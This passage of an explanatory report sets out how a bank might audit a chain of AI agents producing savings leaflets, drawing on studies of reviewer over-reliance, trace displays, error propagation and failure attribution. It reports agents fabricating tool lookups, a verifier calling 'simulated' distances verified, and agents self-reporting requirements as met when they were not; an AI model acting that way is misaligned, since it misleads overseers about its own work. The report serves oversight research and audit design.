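Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions, and participants could read the code, run it and question the agent. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

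Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had fixed the defect than their confidence was. Thoroughness ratings averaged 4.1 when they fixed it and 3.5 when they did not. They also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 on the others, although part of that difference must be repair time. Programming skill helped participants fix the defect, but experience with AI agents did not.

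In two other tasks, the defect made the checks fail visibly. This seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The latter group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Over-reliance means accepting an agent's work without enough grounds, and it can develop through ordinary use. Dissanayake and colleagues quote a regular AI user who stops paying attention "once I know it is doing a good job". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and experienced programmers assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. A compliance officer who has seen the agent approve 50 good leaflets has a sensible reason to read the next one faster, but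 will also be reading fast when a bad one arrives.

### How the display of a trace affects reviewers

One possible solution is to give the officer the agent's trace. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, running three studies of 12 people each with an agent that searches the web.

Participants in the first study had the agent's full list of steps and screenshots, but found this record long and tiring. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them got the right answer.

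The second study compared three ways of summarising the trace. The table covers the tasks in which the agent's answer was wrong.

| Display | Reviewers who judged the answer correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 7.1 minutes |
| Short text with links to the evidence | 52% | 4.9 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 9.0 minutes |

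Each display came with different tasks, so the order is only suggestive. But the participants' comments help explain why the flowchart did badly. Many accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process but not the mistakes within each step.

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each requirement to its evidence. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer did so faster than with the ordinary display, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% against 73%. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The checklist marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's trace listed it as met, even if it wasn't, and the green ticks may have reassured people. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that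 the usual practice of listing and summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability".

The third study had too few participants to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but it does give the bank a reason to be careful with summaries that the agent writes about itself. The compliance officer's display should show the source passage beside the leaflet statement and leave her to add the tick.

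### Whether a human sign-off is worth having

The best reason for a human sign-off is that a person can bring evidence the chain doesn't have. The officer may know that the bank changed the rate last week, just as Chris Rudge knew that a book in Deloitte's report was outside its supposed author's field. Her mistakes are also likely to differ from a model's. If she is named as the person responsible for the leaflet, she has a reason to insist on better evidence, and customers and regulators know whom to ask.

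The argument against adding a human reviewer is that she may contribute little beyond her signature. If she receives the leaflet already marked "approved" and has five minutes to check it, she has the same input as the AI reviewer, plus its verdict, and less time. Her signature could also do harm if it leads the bank to relax its other checks, or if it shifts the blame for an error to her when she had no realistic chance of finding it.

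Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment caught 39% of defects that had already passed another check. If the compliance agent misses 30% of errors and the officer catches 39% of those, 18% get through, and her review would be well worth the time. But the participants had one short function to examine and knew they were in a study. An officer with 60 statements to check and a queue of leaflets may catch far fewer. If she caught only 5% of the errors the agent missed, 28.5% of all errors would still get through.

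On this evidence, the bank should keep the sign-off for accountability but count it as a second review only if the officer does her own checking. She should record her verdict before she sees the agent's. She needs the original sources, enough time to use them, and the authority to stop a leaflet. Since she can't check all 60 statements against 40 sources for every leaflet, the bank should give her the parts where a person adds most, such as the "not verified" items, the rules that need judgement and a random sample of the rest.

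She also needs to find out what she missed. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Some of this gain may come from practice, since no group went without the feedback. The bank could give her similar feedback by planting errors in some of the leaflets she reviews and showing her the results each month. It could also use her catch rate to judge how much her review adds.

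## Auditing a whole chain

The number of errors that reach customers depends on the research and drafting steps as well as the reviews, so an audit has to consider all the steps together.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose the research step leaves 5% of the leaflet's 60 statements wrong, which is three. The drafting agent then spoils 3% of the other 57, or about 1.7, so about 4.7 statements are wrong before review. For a single statement, the chance of an error is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or 7.85%. If the review catches a share *c* of the errors and the bank corrects them all:

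wrong statements left = 60 × 0.0785 × (1 − c)

chance of an error-free leaflet = (1 − 0.0785 × (1 − c))⁶⁰

| Review's catch rate | Wrong statements left | Chance of an error-free leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 4.7 | 0.7% |
| 20% | 3.8 | 2% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 24% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 62% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% |

Even with a 70% catch rate, about three leaflets in four would still go out with at least one error. If better research left only 2.5% of statements wrong at that step, the share of error-free leaflets would rise from 24% to 37%.

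The last column assumes that errors in different statements are independent. They often won't be, because one misread rate table can make several statements wrong. Suppose the 60 statements fall into 12 groups of five, and each group is right or wrong as a whole, both before and after review. Leaflets still have an average of 1.4 errors left, but 75% are error-free and the rest have at least five errors.

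The table also assumes that the review catches errors from both steps equally often. A reviewer who compares the leaflet only with the research notes can't catch errors that were already in the notes. If she catches 70% of the drafting errors and none of the research errors, about 3.5 wrong statements remain per leaflet, and only 3% of leaflets are error-free.

*meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a ten-stage chain for systematic reviews of research, gives a similar calculation. Ten stages that are each 95% accurate would produce a correct result only 60% of the time. The paper describes this estimate as much too pessimistic, partly because people correct some of the errors along the way.

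Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that an agent may reject, revise or adopt a wrong statement it receives. They measured how strongly each agent's output changed when its input contained an error, then combined these measurements along the chain to predict the effect on the final answer. Across six kinds of workflow, their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final effect directly. The bank can run a simple version of this test by putting a wrong rate in the research notes and checking whether the drafting agent flags it or copies it.

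### Where faults enter

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. For each run, they looked for the earliest fault that led to the final failure.

Faults tended to occur early, with the median fault 18% of the way through a run in the larger of two collections (88 runs). Across all 95 runs, 42% of the original faults were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as claiming a lookup that never happened. In ten runs, a manager agent passed its team a garbled or substituted task, so the team never worked on the real question.

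In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41, an agent received it but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. In one of those 19, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. There was some response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but was still based on the same false belief. So if the compliance agent rejects the leaflet for a missing condition, the bank should correct the research notes as well as the leaflet. Otherwise, the next draft may repeat the mistake.

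These figures don't measure how often agents recover from errors, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. A run in which the agent notices contrary evidence and fixes the problem usually succeeds, which keeps it out of the sample. This makes it unsurprising that no response in the sample worked.

An AI model, Claude, did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how well it agrees with human annotators. People had already labelled the decisive step in the 88 runs (the step whose correction would have prevented the failure), which allows a partial comparison. Claude's starting point was within one step of the human label in 59% of runs. It was earlier than the label in 37 runs and later in 11. Some difference is natural, since a false belief can enter a plan well before it leads to an action.

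A content filter crashed the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 longer runs in the larger collection, according to a text search that did not depend on the AI annotation. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. The bank's software could fail in the same way, for example by recording "approved" when the compliance agent crashes.

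### Checks at the hand-offs

If faults enter early, it makes sense to check early. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested this on a chain much like the bank's, in which a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer produced financial reports. They planted 346 wrong figures in the researcher's output. GPT-4o, working without the sources, flagged 72% of them at that point but only 51% in the final report. By then a wrong cost figure might have become a wrong growth rate, and then a sentence about rising costs.

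Part of this drop may be harmless. In a later experiment, about 39% of the planted errors disappeared from the final report without any check, so a checker could not have found them there.

That experiment compared three arrangements. The check was a program that compared figures with reference data.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check after every hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
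| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality of the report, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that when a check happens matters more than whether there is one. But their end check could only detect errors, while the earlier checks passed corrections to the next agent. An end check that can't change the report will leave most of its errors in place. The experiment is good evidence that early corrections work, but it doesn't show that a final check would fail if it could send the report back.

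The three checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors. Together they missed 23.1%, compared with the 10.6% expected from multiplying their miss rates if the checks were independent. The gap arose because the later checks mostly caught errors that the first had already found. For the bank, a check on the research notes is probably worth more than another check at the end.

Quality fell because the agents did not always use the corrections. In about a third of the cases where a check removed a wrong figure, the next agent left a gap. The bank's check should put the correct figure and its source into the notes.

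### Finding the step at fault from the record

When the bank finds an error in a leaflet, it needs to know which step to repair. The simplest method is to give a model the whole trace and ask which step went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) tested this with five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models correctly named the exact step in 43–52% of short runs and 25–39% of long ones. They correctly named the responsible agent more often, in 57–67% of short runs and 57–82% of long ones.

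Other methods build a dependency graph, which records the earlier steps that each step used. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model build this graph, mark the steps that may have broken the task's requirements, and follow their effects forward. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent compared two rankings at step 16, and step 19 reported that the rankings shared five films, when the correct answer was six. The table contained the missing film, so the error was in the comparison at step 16.

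With the model GLM-5.2, this method found the exact step in 52.7% of 184 failed runs, compared with 43.5% for the best earlier method tested. On the longest runs, of 33 to 130 steps, it was right only 17.2% of the time. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also traces how errors spread, but it looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves too. Using the older GPT-4o, it found the exact step in 32.8% of the long runs and 50.0% of the short ones in the same collection. It named the right agent in 74.1% of the long runs and 66.7% of the short ones.

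Planted errors are much easier to locate than natural ones. The graph method found 80.3% of them in a separate test. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program on labelled failures to rank steps by their wording. It found the exact step for 90.9% of planted errors but only 27.1% of natural failures in another collection. A list of likely faulty steps may be more useful to the bank than a single answer. In a third collection, with 126 natural failures, the program ranked the faulty step first 37% of the time and in its top three 78% of the time.

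Some accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always blaming the last step for a failure, without reading anything, was right 67–96% of the time on the tests they examined. But in Duan and colleagues' results, the same rule was right only 2% of the time on one set of natural failures.

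There may also be no single step at fault. Naagarajan and Streif examined failures by agents in simulated customer service, looking for a step after which the correct actions could no longer achieve the goal. They found such a step in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). In the others, the agent had stopped while success was still possible. The missing twelve-month limit is a similar case, since a later agent could have asked about conditions or caught the omission.

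### Replacing one step and running the chain again

A trace can show that the research notes omitted the limit, but not what the drafting agent would have done with fuller notes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody should blame part of an agent's history for a failure without changing that part and rerunning the agent, or using a method tested against such reruns.

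For the leaflet, the bank would restore the chain to the point just before drafting. It would replace "rate: 4%" in the notes with "4% for new customers, for twelve months", leave everything else alone, and run the drafting agent five times. It would also run the agent five times with the original notes, because a second attempt may succeed by luck. The effect of the change is:

effect = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original

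If all five drafts from the fuller note state the limit and none from the short note do, the short note very probably caused the omission. If three from the fuller note and two from the short note state it, the difference could easily be chance.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this formula to test 13 models on 62 failures by agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. Each model read a failed run and replaced one action, and the original agent then continued from that point. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the comparison runs. The differences between models were too small to establish a ranking, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

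In the comparison runs, Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action, and the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Without these runs, they could have credited such successes to a useless diagnosis.

The method scores whether a correction repairs the run, even if the original cause remains. For example, a model can repair a run by correcting the final email when the mistake began much earlier. That is enough to save one leaflet, but the bank also wants to prevent the next error, so it should try correcting the earliest plausible step first.

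*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) similarly regenerates one step and measures how the range of outcomes shifts. The paper validates this method only on artificial cases with known causes.

Restoring a chain exactly is hard because a saved copy can leave out something that affects later steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies behaved differently from the original run in nine of the 24 states when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved copies had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and storing it fixed the problem. Comparing reruns would not have revealed the omission, because copies of the same state always agreed with one another.

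This experiment used no language model, and the final results never differed, so the practical effect is uncertain. But the bank should first rerun the chain unchanged and compare the result with the original run. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, exact repetition may be impossible, in which case the bank will have to compare success rates over several runs.

### An audit procedure

The bank can combine these methods with the tests for individual steps.

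1. Map every step and hand-off, including the software that connects the agents.
2. Rank them by the harm a failure would do and by how little the bank can see.
3. Choose a test for each one.
4. Sample finished work, partly at random and partly by risk.
5. Decide in advance which results will stop a release.
6. Trace each error to its source and repair that step.
7. Repeat the tests after any change of model, prompt, tools or vendor.

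The map for the savings leaflet might look like this. Here the bank rents its compliance agent and runs everything else itself.

| Step or hand-off | Harm if it fails | What the bank can see | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the research agent | High, because every agent works on the wrong task | Everything | Comparison with the original request |
| Research | High, because later steps inherit its errors | Full trace | Coverage, and claims matched to tool calls |
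| Hand-off of the notes | High, because conditions can drop out | The sources and the notes | Local test of each note against its source |
| Drafting | Medium, because the review may catch its errors | Full trace | Comparison of figures and qualifiers with the notes |
| Compliance review | High, because no later step checks the leaflet | Verdicts and quoted passages | Planted errors and matched pairs |
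| Orchestrator | High, because it can release a failed leaflet | Its log | A leaflet that must fail, and a review that crashes |

The compliance review ranks first because its failures are harmful and hard to see. The research step and its hand-off come next. The orchestrator is easy to overlook, but in each of three research systems, more than half of the errors that Hirsch and colleagues traced came from the orchestrator.

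### What a clean sample shows

The risk-based sample consists of the statements most likely to do harm, such as those about rates, conditions and deposit protection, and the officer checks them in every leaflet. She uses the random sample to estimate how often the chain is wrong overall. She should keep the results separate, because the error rate among risky statements is a poor guide to the rate among the others.

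Suppose she draws 60 statements at random from last month's approved leaflets and finds no errors. The reasoning is the same as for 100 clean statements from an unrecorded step. If the true share of wrong statements is *p*, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

She can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 4.9% of the statements are wrong. Dividing three by the sample size approximates this upper limit.

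| Random statements checked, with no errors | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Finding no errors in 60 statements is still consistent with an error rate of 4.9%, which would mean almost three wrong statements in an average leaflet. That upper bound holds only if the officer recognises every error. If she catches only 80% of them, it rises to 6.1%. She should draw statements from many leaflets, because those from one leaflet may share a faulty source.

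The bank can use the same formula to choose a stopping rule. The second and third rows below use the error rates that remain after reviews catch 70% and 20% of errors, respectively.

| True share of wrong statements | Chance of finding at least one error in 60 | Chance of finding at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26% | 4% |
| 2.4% | 76% | 41% |
| 6.3% | 98% | 90% |

If the bank suspended the chain after a single error, it would suspend a fairly good chain about one month in four. If it waited for two errors, it would miss the 2.4% chain more often than not. A reasonable compromise is to trace the cause after one error and suspend the chain after two. The rule for an individual leaflet should be stricter, with any wrong or unverified rate or condition stopping its release.

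The bank should write these rules down before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a manager with a deadline can decide that the one error found was a special case, or order another sample and report only the clean one.

When the chain changes, old samples lose much of their value. The bank can then run a saved set of leaflets and planted errors through the new version and start a new random sample.

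### The cost and the finding

The following times are assumptions for a chain in which each statement links to its source passage and programs do the comparisons that need no judgement.

| Work | Amount | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Each month* | | | |
| Check random statements | 60 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Plant errors and confirm them | 20 | 9 | 3.0 |
| Judge the agent's reports on the test copies | 20 | 3 | 1.0 |
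| Test the orchestrator | 2 | 15 | 0.5 |
| *Each leaflet* | | | |
| Check statements about rates, conditions and limits | 15 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Resolve items marked "fail" or "not verified" | 10 | 3 | 0.5 |

The monthly work takes 8.5 hours and each leaflet another 1.5. A bank that publishes 20 leaflets a month therefore spends about 1.9 hours per leaflet, compared with four hours to check all 60 statements by hand. A bank that publishes only three would spend 4.3 hours per leaflet, so it should check every statement by hand instead.

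For the savings leaflet, suppose the drafting agent has now added both conditions on the rate. The officer's finding might read:

> The leaflet should not be released until the product manager confirms the 4% rate, which may be out of date because source 12 is undated, and the research agent reads the nine of 40 sources it did not open. The 15 statements about rates, conditions and limits match their sources, and the leaflet says that the 4% rate is for new customers and lasts twelve months. Nobody has individually checked the other 45 statements. The compliance agent approved them, but it caught only 14 of 20 planted errors, which suggests a catch rate between 48% and 85%. The orchestrator held back a test leaflet that failed review and another whose review crashed. A check of 60 random statements from last month's approved leaflets found no errors, though up to 4.9% of statements could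 still be wrong. Reviewer time is 1.5 hours for this leaflet, plus its share of 8.5 hours a month.
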